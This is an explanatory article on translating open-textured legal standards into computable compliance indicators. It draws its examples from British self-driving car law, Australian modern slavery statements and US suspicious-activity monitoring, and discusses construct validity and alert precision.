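# Turning vague regulatory standards into machine-checkable risk indicators

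## What is a vague legal standard, and why do lawmakers write them?

A legal standard is a norm that people need judgement to apply, such as a duty to drive safely or to treat customers fairly. Statutes and regulators' rulebooks contain many standards. Computers now do much of the routine work of checking whether firms comply with the law, but a program can test only what somebody has expressed as data, such as a speed, a date, or a yes or no answer. Regulators, firms and software makers therefore replace the standard with indicators that a program can evaluate. This takes legal interpretation as much as engineering, because somebody must decide what the standard means before anybody can write the test.

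Great Britain's law on self-driving cars is a current example. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel "safely", which the Act defines as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard". The minister must also write a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A car's computer can log speed, braking and distance from the car ahead many times a second, but it does not log whether the driving is careful.

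The government's page for its research on *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The phrase is old but still lacks a clear definition. When the Department for Transport asked for evidence in 2025, respondents listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking, but no definition emerged. The department's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), instead offers ten draft principles. Most of them still need a reader's judgement, such as the one calling for "timely and contextually appropriate action" in response to hazards. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It left the target out because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results, police collision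 data are unreliable in some regions, and collision figures arrive only after the minister has had to decide. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027.

### Rules and standards

The alternative to a standard is a rule, whose outcome follows from facts the lawmaker specified in advance. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule. Given a reliable speed reading, a program can apply it with a single comparison, and any two programmers would write the same one. A duty to drive safely is a standard. Driving at 100 km/h may be safe on a dry, empty motorway and reckless in fog, so whoever applies the duty has to look into the circumstances and weigh them against each other, using weights that the text doesn't specify.

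Most laws mix vague standards with precise rules. The section of the Act that contains "careful and competent" also provides that a revised statement takes effect 40 days after the minister lays it before Parliament, unless either House objects, and lists the days that do not count toward the 40. A calendar program could apply that rule without a lawyer's help.

### Core, penumbra and open texture

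The standard account of why legal words leave some cases unsettled comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with them at all. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases, because it can begin only after someone has classified the roller skates as a vehicle or not, and the features of the skates do not determine the answer. In Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and a sound decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

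Hart had ruled out deduction for the penumbra, which was a problem for people who wanted to automate legal reasoning. Knowledge-based programs worked mainly by deduction, as Bench-Capon and Visser noted in their 1997 paper *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*. Some builders restricted their programs to easy cases. Others made the user answer every open question, such as whether a claimant had good cause for a late claim, and let the program deduce the rest. Bench-Capon and Visser found neither solution satisfying, because sorting easy cases from hard ones is itself difficult and much of legal reasoning is resolving the hard ones.

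The American legal theorist Lon Fuller disagreed with Hart that a rule's words alone can settle the core cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined residents who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to be claiming that a rule's language can never, by itself, determine a legal outcome. A program can safely handle the core cases if Hart is right, but if Fuller is right, even a speed check will sometimes give the wrong answer, for instance about a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital. Either way, the difference between rules and standards is one of degree and depends on how often a reader must look past the words.

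Hart later called this feature of law its "open texture", a phrase the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. One of Waismann's examples was gold. Chemists might define gold by its spectrum and then meet a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Even a well-drafted definition can leave such a case unsettled, because the question had never come up. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can remove with a more exact rule. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres, but no such agreement can cover every case that nobody has yet imagined.

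Legal terms run into such cases. "Mother" seemed precise until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. In 2022 a Texas driver who was 34 weeks pregnant contested a ticket for using a lane reserved for cars with at least two occupants, arguing that her unborn child counted as an occupant after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. A camera that counts heads applies the lane rule as everyone had understood it, but it can't help decide whether an unborn child is an occupant.

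Scholars dispute whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that they did not, and attributes the confusion to the English translation of Waismann's *Porosität der Begriffe*, literally "porosity of concepts". Writers on law and computing mostly use the looser legal sense. For Bench-Capon and Visser, a concept is open-textured if the conditions for applying it are not tightly stated and courts must resolve them case by case. People can largely agree on which words in a statute are open in this sense, as *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024) found, but that agreement does not settle what the words mean.

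### Kinds of unsettled language

A legal phrase can be indeterminate in several ways, and a programmer needs to handle each one differently. *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas* (Krištofík, 2024) follows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in separating ambiguity, vagueness and contestability. The list should also include under-specification and discretion.

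An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. Krištofík's example is a regulation of "banks", which could concern financial institutions or the land beside rivers. Context usually makes clear which one is meant.

A vague expression has one meaning, but it is unclear whether it applies in borderline cases. For example, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". One infraction in a million kilometres would presumably pass and one in every kilometre would not, but a fully informed person could be unsure about some rates in between. More data about the car would not help, because the doubt is about what the words cover. A regulator can remove the doubt by choosing a number, but will then have to justify why cases just on the wrong side of it fail.

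Under-specified language leaves out a detail. For example, the Act gives the person in charge of a self-driving car a "transition period" to take back control, starting when the car issues its demand. The Act does not set the period's length in seconds, but leaves the minister to impose requirements that make it long enough. A programmer cannot set a timer for the period until someone supplies a figure.

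When a law grants discretion, it leaves the decision to a particular person. For example, before writing the safety principles, the minister must consult "such representative organisations as the Secretary of State thinks fit". The minister's opinion is legally decisive, so a program that worked out the most suitable organisations would not show whether the minister had complied. It could, however, check whether the organisations consulted include representatives of business, road users and road safety, as the Act requires.

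A contestable term contains a value judgement, and people with different values use competing standards to apply it. Krištofík's example is "democracy", which can mean representative government to one person and direct participation to another. The draft safety principles use such a term in their warning against a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". One analyst might compare cyclists' risk with what it was before self-driving cars arrived, while another might compare it with the benefit car passengers have gained. A computer can calculate both, but crash data cannot show which comparison is fair.

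A single phrase can have several of these problems. "Acceptably safe" has no sharp cutoff, and it also raises the question of how much danger other people should have to accept.

### Why lawmakers leave the words open

Krištofík treats indeterminate language as a deliberate choice by the lawmaker. The most common reason for it is that legislators cannot foresee every case. Hart argued that because they do not know what situations will arise, they have not settled what they would want in them. A council that banned vehicles to keep its park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's electric toy car. General wording leaves that choice to whoever decides the case.

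Changing technology makes the problem worse. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes a self-driving feature as "a combination of mechanical or electronic operations" and mentions no particular sensor or type of software. If Parliament had written the safety test around 2024 equipment, rather than using a standard about how safely the vehicle drives, which can stay the same, it would have had to amend the Act whenever manufacturers changed their designs.

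Open wording also helps opponents agree on a text. When an earlier government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to a "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. Parliament's eventual wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", accommodates both views but left the minister to settle the disagreement. The minister has now proposed "equivalent" and is receiving the same objections.

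Lawmakers also use vague standards to make evasion harder. When a threshold is fixed, people know exactly how far they can go. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid a report can split one large deposit into several smaller ones. A duty to report "suspicious" transactions covers the split deposits too. But a vague standard also leaves honest firms unsure where the limit is, and it lets a dishonest firm claim that its convenient reading was reasonable.

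### Paying for precision before or after

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. A lawmaker works out the content of a rule before anybody acts, while an adjudicator works out the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for the adjudicator who later judges them.

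It follows that the number of cases matters. Let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, and *c* the extra cost of applying the standard to one case. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

*n* × *c* > *F*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator would have to spend £2 million to work out a safe minimum distance between vehicles, and that each assessment under a general standard costs £500 more than a check against a fixed distance. A rule setting the fixed distance would pay for itself after 4,000 assessments. Rules suit speeding, which happens constantly and in much the same form, while standards suit rare and varied events, such as a self-driving car's response to a flooded junction.

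People are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so Kaplow expected conduct to follow the content of rules more closely than that of standards. This analysis assumes that everybody knows the cost of compliance. If only the firm knows it, a standard lets the firm behave strategically in ways that a rule would not.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates the distinction. The crudeness people often complain of in rules comes from the rules' simplicity. A flat speed limit of 100 km/h, for example, penalizes a safe driver at 105 and permits a dangerous one at 95. A more detailed rule could vary the limit with rain, traffic and vehicle weight, while a court applying a standard could look at one factor and ignore the rest. Drivers would struggle to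 remember a limit with ten variables, but a car's software could apply it easily, so automation makes detailed rules more practical than they were in 1992.

When lawmakers write a vague standard, someone still has to work out what it requires. Anyone who programs a check for "careful and competent" driving has to do a rule-maker's work by deciding in advance what the phrase means. Parliament chose to leave that question open, and a court may later disagree with the programmer's answer.

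### Regtech, suptech, rules as code and indicators

Regtech, short for regulatory technology, is technology that firms use to comply with regulation, such as the software a bank uses to screen payments for signs of money laundering. The bank or the software vendor decides what counts as a sign.

Suptech, or supervisory technology, is technology that regulators use to supervise firms. A regulator might use it to rank firms for inspection based on the reports they file. The regulator chooses which signs to look for in those reports, and a mistaken choice can send inspectors to the wrong firm.

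Rules as code is the practice of publishing or rewriting legal rules in a form that a computer can execute. It suits provisions like the 40-day period in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but it is of little use for a standard like "careful and competent" until somebody defines the phrase or judges by hand whether the standard is met.

An indicator is an observable sign, score or question used as evidence of whether somebody has met a standard. One possible indicator of careful driving is how often a car brakes harshly per 1,000 kilometres, since respondents to the Department for Transport named smooth driving as a mark of care. A program can quickly count those events from the car's log. The count is only evidence, because a careful driver also brakes harshly when a child runs into the road.

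## How is a legal standard turned into an indicator?

Turning a standard into an indicator takes a series of choices, including which provision to check and what to do when the indicator's result is unclear. Interpretation comes first, as Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law*, an editorial about organisations preparing for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

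Australia's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* is a useful example because some of its requirements are nearly unambiguous and others are very open to interpretation. Large organisations must write a statement each year on the risks of modern slavery in their operations and supply chains. Modern slavery includes practices such as forced labour, human trafficking and the worst forms of child labour. More than 3,000 corporations have to write these statements, in any format they like, and officials cannot read them all closely. In *AIMS.au*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) turned the Act's criteria into questions and had people label the sentences of 5,731 statements, so that others could use the labelled sentences to train and test language models.

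### Four levels between a concept and a score

Social scientists faced this problem long before programmers, when they tried to measure things that no instrument can read, such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out four levels. The *background concept* is the range of meanings people attach to a term. The *systematised concept* is the formulation a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. An *indicator* is a procedure for scoring cases, and a *score* is the result for one case. Operationalisation is the move from the systematised concept to the indicator.

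One of the Act's criteria concerns the actions a company has taken against modern slavery risks. The background concept includes everything people might mean by acting on such risks, from signing a pledge to leaving a country. A systematised concept might be "steps the company has already taken to find or reduce the risks". The indicator could be a yes-or-no question about the company's statement, and the score would be the answer for one statement.

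When a score looks odd, researchers may go back and reword the question or the definition behind it. The AIMS.au team, for example, alternated between small rounds of labelling and revisions to its instructions.

The levels help people find out what they disagree about. Two reviewers may score a statement differently because they define "action" differently, or because they share a definition but doubt that the question captures it. Adcock and Collier would treat only the doubt about the question as a measurement problem, and would argue about the definition separately. They let scholars choose among plausible definitions to suit their research, but somebody translating a statute has less freedom, because a court can reject a definition even if it works well for analysing data.

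Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this way of thinking to computational systems. Many programs estimate something they cannot observe, which social scientists call a construct. For example, a program might estimate socioeconomic status from income. This assumes a relationship between the two, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists often forget the assumption and treat the measure as the construct itself. The degree to which a measure captures its construct is its *construct validity*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges.

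### Choosing the provision and taking it apart

Choosing which provision to check is a legal and policy decision, usually made by a regulator's policy staff or a firm's compliance lawyers. They also have to identify which passages have legal force and which version to use, since legislatures amend statutes. In the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's November 2024 compilation of the Modern Slavery Act, the introductory outline gives the reporting threshold as revenue of "more than $100 million", but the operative definition in section 5 gives it as "at least $100 million". A program that used the outline would wrongly excuse a company with revenue of exactly $100 million. DataLex's *Modern Slavery Act*, an encoding of the statute, repeats the outline's wording, so anybody building on it needs to know which passage governs.

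Indicators also depend on which country's law applies. *AIMSCheck* (2025) compares the Australian Act with its British and Canadian counterparts and finds that all three require approval and a signature. The Australian law gives more detail on reducing risk, and it alone requires companies to describe how they consulted the entities they own or control. A team could probably reuse a question about approval in all three countries, but it would have to check its other questions against each law.

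The next step is to break each requirement into who is bound, what they must do, and which conditions and exceptions apply. The table shows this breakdown for two of the Australian requirements.

| Part of the duty | Approval | Actions against the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | A company with consolidated revenue of at least A$100 million that is Australian, or does business in Australia, at any time in the reporting period | The same |
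| What is required | The principal governing body approves the statement, and the statement gives details of the approval | The statement describes what the company and any entities it owns or controls have done to assess and address the risks, "including due diligence and remediation processes" |
| Deadline | Six months after the reporting period ends | The same |
| Exception | A company covered by a joint statement need not file its own, and another company's board may be able to approve the joint one | A joint statement must still describe the actions for each company it covers |

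A lawyer has to do most of the work of turning a legal standard into an indicator. Once the parts of the standard are clear, a programmer can turn some of them into data fields and comparisons, such as revenue ≥ 100,000,000 or filing date ≤ deadline.

Taking the duties apart also prevents a mistake about what they require. The actions criterion only requires a company to describe what it has done. A company that has done little can therefore comply by describing that little, and even an excellent programme doesn't satisfy the criterion if the statement leaves it out. An indicator of how hard a company fights modern slavery would not measure compliance with this criterion, although most readers of these statements would like to know that.

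### Marking the open terms and defining them

Someone then has to mark each word in the text that needs judgement. Lawyers can do this in advance, but programmers often find words the lawyers missed when they try to write a test and can't.

The approval requirement has few such words. The Act defines the principal governing body as the body with primary responsibility for governing the entity, such as a company's board of directors or a pension fund's board of trustees. It does not define "details", so it is unclear whether a statement must give the date of the approval.

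The Act leaves almost every important word in the actions criterion undefined, including "describe", "actions", "assess", "address", "due diligence" and "remediation". Bora and colleagues had the same difficulty with the criteria as a whole, because the Act does not define relevant information or specify how much is enough. Another criterion requires any other information that the company considers relevant, and none of the team's eleven questions covers it.

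For each open term, the translator then settles a working definition. This is the most consequential legal choice in the process. The best people to make it are the regulator's lawyers, although researchers and software vendors often make it for them. For the word "actions", the statute offers one example, which mentions developing policies and training staff. So a policy counts, and a definition restricted to factory inspections would be too narrow. The word "taken" suggests that promises don't count. A workable definition might be:

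*An action is a step that the company, or an entity it owns or controls, has already taken, or a process it already has in place, to find out where modern slavery may occur, reduce the risk of it, or deal with cases.*

The phrase "including due diligence and remediation processes" in the definition is ambiguous. Lawyers could disagree about whether it requires every statement to describe both processes, or requires a company to describe them only if it has them.

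The AIMS.au team consulted government guidance and the Attorney-General's Department, then split the criterion into separate questions about reducing risk and about remediation. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2026) defines remediation with two "key rules" in ordinary language. If a company has declared a case of modern slavery that it caused or contributed to, its statement should describe what it did to put it right. If the company has found no case, it "may still" describe what it would do about one. The rules come with examples of what does and does not count as remediation, and general efforts to prevent slavery do not count. These rules are much easier to apply than the statute's single word, but "may" leaves a reviewer unsure how to score a company that has found no cases and says nothing about remediation.

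A loose definition can make an indicator inaccurate even when the legal requirement is nearly precise. Xu and colleagues describe the approval criterion as requiring explicit attribution to the principal governing body "or CEO". A company's principal governing body is its board, not its chief executive. A program built on that description would pass a statement that only the chief executive had approved, which the Act's wording does not appear to allow.

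### Choosing the evidence and writing the question

The choice of evidence is partly technical, because an analyst has to work with the data available, but a lawyer should decide whether those data are relevant to the duty. In this case the obvious evidence is the statement itself, which anyone can read for free on a government register.

That evidence is better for some requirements than for others. The duty to describe actions concerns the contents of the statement, so the text is direct evidence of whether the company has complied. The approval requirement is nearly crisp, but it is harder to verify than the open duty to describe actions, because approval happens in a boardroom. A program can check that the statement gives details of an approval, but it can't tell whether the board really voted. The best evidence of that would be the board's minutes, which the Act does not require companies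 to file.

Analysts also decide which unit of text to score. Bora and colleagues chose single sentences. Labelling whole paragraphs or statements might have been simpler, but it would have been less useful for training models, and they expected people without legal training to apply such broad labels inconsistently. However, scoring single sentences makes the results depend on how the text is split. The model that Xu and colleagues trained was sensitive to broken sentences that had lost words such as "approved by", which its rules required. The legal duty applies to the whole statement, regardless of where a PDF converter splits a line.

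The question about approval is easy to write: *Does the statement say that the entity's principal governing body approved it?* The answer is yes for "The board of directors approved this statement on 12 November 2025" and no for "Our leadership is proud to support this statement", which mentions neither the board nor an approval. If the statement says that "the governance council" approved it, a reviewer has to find out what that council does.

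For the actions criterion, a careful drafter could write either of these indicators:

- **One-action test.** Does at least one sentence describe an action, as defined above, to assess *or* address the risks? If *n* is the number of such sentences, the statement passes when *n* ≥ 1.
- **Four-part test.** Does the statement describe an action to assess the risks, an action to address them, a due diligence process and a remediation process, with a concrete detail about each? Each part scores 1 or 0, and the statement passes when the total is 4.

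Now suppose that an invented furniture importer, Wattle & Pine, publishes this:

> In 2025 we adopted a supplier code that bans forced labour, and we trained 40 purchasing staff to recognise the signs of it. We are deeply committed to ethical sourcing. Next year we will begin auditing our timber suppliers.

Wattle & Pine passes the one-action test on its first sentence, which describes a policy and some training. The second sentence expresses an attitude and the third makes a promise, so neither adds anything. Under the four-part test, the company scores one point for addressing the risks and might get another for due diligence, if the reviewer thinks a supplier code qualifies. It gets nothing for assessment, because the audits have not begun, and nothing for remediation. Its total is one or two, so it fails.

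The two tests use the same definition of an action and the same text, but even a perfect reader would get opposite results from them because their drafters read the sentence in the statute differently. The one-action test treats "assess and address" as "assess or address", while the four-part test treats both processes after "including" as compulsory. Wattle & Pine's lawyer could add that the company has taken no action to assess its risks, and so has described every action it took.

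### Setting the threshold and handling unclear cases

The approval question needs no threshold beyond yes or no. The actions criterion does need one, and whoever sets it at one action, or at four parts, is deciding how much description the law requires, even though the threshold looks like a technical setting in a program. The regulator should make that decision, but an analyst or a vendor often does.

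Some thresholds are easy to compute but measure content poorly. If a program required, say, ten sentences about reducing risk, a company could pass by repeating itself, while one that explained its work in six clear sentences would fail. The length of a statement is also a poor guide to its content. Bora and colleagues found that, on average, only about 20% of the sentences in a statement were relevant even to risk reduction, the topic with the most relevant text.

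If a language model does the scoring, someone may also have to choose how confident it must be before the program flags a statement as deficient. Requiring more confidence usually improves precision, which is the share of flags that are right, and lowers recall, which is the share of deficient statements that get flagged. An analyst can measure this trade-off, but the regulator has to decide, as a matter of policy, how many good companies it is prepared to bother to catch one more bad statement.

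Some cases will stay unclear wherever the threshold is, so the indicator should have a third result that sends the case to a person. Agreement between human reviewers helps to predict where these cases will arise. For the harder questions in AIMS.au, two people labelled each statement independently, and a third corrected the labels if the first two overlapped too little. The team reported the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

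κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.86 for the question about consultation and 0.74 overall, but only 0.58 for the question about reducing risk, the lowest of the eight. The team considered approval simple enough for one person to label. Even trained reviewers working from the same detailed instructions often disagreed about which sentences described efforts to reduce risk, so an indicator for that criterion will need to send many cases to a person. High agreement would not prove that the labels were legally right, since reviewers can agree by following the same mistaken instruction.

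A regulator must also decide how to respond to an unclear or failing result, within the limits the law sets. Under the Act, the minister may ask a company to explain or fix a failure only when "reasonably satisfied" that it occurred. The company gets at least 28 days to respond. If it does not comply, the minister may publish its name, and the company can ask a tribunal to review that decision. A program can suggest which statements an official should read, but a failing score does not by itself show that the minister is reasonably satisfied. For Wattle & Pine, a sensible result would be a referral with the note "no action to assess risks found". The official could then ask the company whether it had taken any.

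### Checking the indicator against the standard

Once a team has an indicator, it can test whether the indicator measures what the law requires. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, three of which are especially useful for legal standards.

*Content validity* is the degree to which an indicator covers everything in the concept and nothing else. Adcock and Collier check for both missing elements and elements that don't belong. In one of their examples, scholars defined democracy as including the right to vote for everyone, but scored countries only on whether men could vote. The one-action test has the same gap, because a company can pass without describing any attempt to assess its risks. The four-part test has the opposite fault, because it requires a concrete detail about each part, which may be good practice but is not in the statute. A lawyer can find both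 faults by comparing the questions with the text, before anyone scores a statement.

*Convergent validity* is the degree to which an indicator's results agree with those of other, trusted measures of the same thing. Suppose that 90 of 100 statements pass the one-action test and 30 pass the four-part test. Any statement that passes the four-part test also passes the one-action test, so the tests agree on 30 passes and 10 failures, or 40% of the statements. Chance would produce agreement on 34% (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), which gives a kappa of about 0.09. On these figures, the two tests do not measure the same thing, although both are labelled "describes actions taken".

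The comparison does not show which test is better, so the team needs scores from people who have read the statements carefully in light of the law. The AIMS.au project set aside 50 statements for this purpose, and three experts labelled them, discussing each disagreement until they agreed. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. For example, two programs that search for the word "audit" would produce the same result for Wattle & Pine, but both would count audits that nobody has carried out.

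*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets the height of a worktop by the owner's standing height. The measurement may be accurate, but an owner who uses a wheelchair can't reach the worktop. If companies learned that the regulator used the one-action test, they could write only one safe sentence about training. The four-part test could encourage them to write about remediation processes they don't use. The regulator has to decide whether such effects are acceptable, and a statistician can help by checking how statements change after companies learn of the test.

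The consequences also depend on the penalty, which may soon change. In July 2026 the Australian government announced plans for civil penalties for companies that break their existing duties under the Act, as Kelly (2026) reported in *"Red tape": Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*. It also plans to make it a crime for large companies to fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains, unless they took "reasonable steps". Carolino (2026) reported in *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for 'failure to prevent' modern slavery* that consultation began in August. "Reasonable steps" is another open standard, and companies will want to know in advance which steps count. The existing indicators would also need to be reviewed. The four-part test may be good enough for choosing which statements an official reads first, but a regulator that used it to impose fines would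 have to show that the Act requires all four parts.

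## How do regulators and firms turn broad duties into warning signs?

Researchers wrote the AIMS.au questions, but in finance, regulators and firms write the indicators and apply them to customers every day. The duty to report suspicious transactions is an example of each stage of this work, from the text of the law to a person reading an alert.

Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a suspicious activity report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, a transaction involves the proceeds of crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. For most transactions, the duty starts at $5,000. A program can check that threshold, but the rest of the test depends on what a bank ought to find odd. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which received 4.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year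 in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

### From suspicion to red flags

Public bodies start to make broad duties specific by publishing "red flags", which are signs that a customer or payment may be linked to crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wrote one such list for cryptocurrencies and similar assets. FIAU Malta, the country's financial intelligence unit, says FATF drew on more than 100 case studies. The flags include technology that hides who is paying, links to countries with weak controls, and irregular payment patterns. FATF's handout on the list, *Virtual Assets Red Flag Indicators of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, cautions that a single indicator is not necessarily proof of crime, but that several with little or no business explanation call for a closer look.

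FinCEN writes lists of red flags for particular schemes. On 30 March 2026, FinCEN (2026) published 24 red flags for fraud against Medicare, Medicaid and other public health programmes, drawing on banks' earlier reports, public sources and information from law enforcement. In one case it describes, prosecutors allege that a criminal organisation bought dozens of medical equipment companies, paid foreign nationals and others to pose as their owners, and submitted more than $10.6 billion in false claims. The first red flag closely resembles that scheme. A customer who has neither permanent US residence nor significant experience in health care tries to open an account for a newly established or purchased health care company. An honest immigrant who has just bought a home-care business could also match this description.

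The flags are more specific than "suspicious", but many are still vague standards. A program can check whether several accounts share an internet address, but it can't check for a "significant increase in reimbursements soon after a change in beneficial ownership" until somebody sets numerical thresholds for "significant" and "soon". Another flag, large cash withdrawals "for no readily apparent business reason", is nearly as vague as the duty it is meant to clarify.

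FinCEN tells banks that no single flag determines whether activity is suspicious, and that they should also consider the customer's history, normal practice in the business, and whether the customer shows several flags. The advisory doesn't give the flags weights or estimate how often honest health care companies show them, so a bank that wants to combine the flags into a score has to supply the weights and estimates itself.

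### From red flags to monitoring rules

FinCEN says financial institutions may use its red flags to improve their monitoring systems, but the bank or its software vendor writes the rules. The FFIEC, a council of federal and state regulators, gives some typical filters in its manual for US bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. One flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, just below the level at which banks must report cash automatically. Another flags smaller cash transactions, such as $3,000 each, that add up to a large sum, such as $30,000 over 15 days.

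A programmer could write the second filter as

total cash deposits in any 15 days ≥ $30,000, with each deposit below $10,000.

This rule would flag both a customer splitting up drug money to avoid a report and a restaurant that deposits $3,000 in takings on ten evenings out of fifteen. The deposits look identical in the data because the bank's computer does not record where the cash came from.

Rules can also miss the conduct they are meant to find. The manual's example is a filter for split deposits that flags a customer only when their daily cash exceeds $10,000. People who split deposits usually stay slightly below that figure, so the filter would miss them.

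More adaptive systems compare customers with their own past behaviour or with similar customers. This helps with the restaurant, whose steady deposits would soon look normal. But FFIEC warns that a customer's history can also mislead. A cheque-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers, so one that has deposited large amounts of cash since it opened is behaving very strangely for that kind of business, even though its behaviour is consistent.

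Examiners expect managers to document their thresholds, explain why they suit the bank's risks, and test them periodically. However, the consultancy Stout interprets SR 26-2, recent US supervisory guidance on model risk, to mean that basic alert thresholds may no longer count as "models" and so may not need the full set of model checks.

### From alerts to reports

After an alert, an investigator reviews what the bank knows about the customer and recommends whether to file a report, and then a designated person or committee decides. FFIEC lists innocent events that can set off an alert, such as a house sale, an inheritance or a gift. The usual 30-day deadline for filing therefore starts only once a review has found the transaction suspicious in the legal sense, not when the alert appears.

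FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment". It tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding, and not to criticise a bank that followed its process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Examiners can't easily settle whether a payment was suspicious, so they mostly check instead whether the bank had a procedure and followed it.

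A bank that is unsure whether to report a customer's activity has good reasons to file. Federal law protects it from civil liability for reporting, and it is barred from telling the customer about the report, so a mistaken report rarely leads to a dispute. Failing to comply with the Act can be expensive, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. In the experience of one lawyer at the firm Adams & Reese, many of the resulting reports rested largely on cash activity, thresholds, or unusual but lawful conduct.

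### Why most alerts are wrong

Even a good monitoring rule will produce mostly false alerts if the activity it looks for is rare. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly suspicious transactions that the system flags.

In this invented example, a bank processes one million transactions, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are truly suspicious. Its system flags 90% of those and 2% of the other 999,000.

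| | Truly suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 / 20,880, or about 4.3%. About 22 of every 23 alerts will therefore be false, and reviewing all 20,880 at 20 minutes each will take the bank almost 7,000 hours. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the system, because a system that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of transactions correctly, compared with 98% for this one.

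In general, if *p* is the share of transactions that are truly suspicious, *r* is recall, and *f* is the share of innocent transactions that the system flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 0.1%, better recall barely improves precision. Catching all 1,000 suspicious transactions would raise it only to 4.8%, while halving *f* to 1% would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the alerts to be right, the system could flag only about 0.09% of innocent transactions. Applying the same system to a riskier group of customers would raise precision to 31% if 1% of their transactions were suspicious.

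The system is still useful despite the low figure. A flagged transaction has a 4.3% chance of being suspicious, compared with 0.1% for a random one. That is enough to justify looking at the transaction, but it would be a very poor reason to close someone's account.

A bank can estimate precision from its own reviews, but recall is much harder to estimate because nobody reviews the transactions that raised no alert. In the example, the 100 missed transactions are spread among 979,020 others. A bank that checked 1,000 transactions at random from this combined group would most likely find none of the missed ones, and would have to check nearly 10,000 to expect to find one.

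### What the published figures measure

Real figures on alert precision are incomplete and depend on what counts as a correct alert. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to precision, since one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from an employee.

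Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The institute has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. The figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. Authorised users ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal year 2025.

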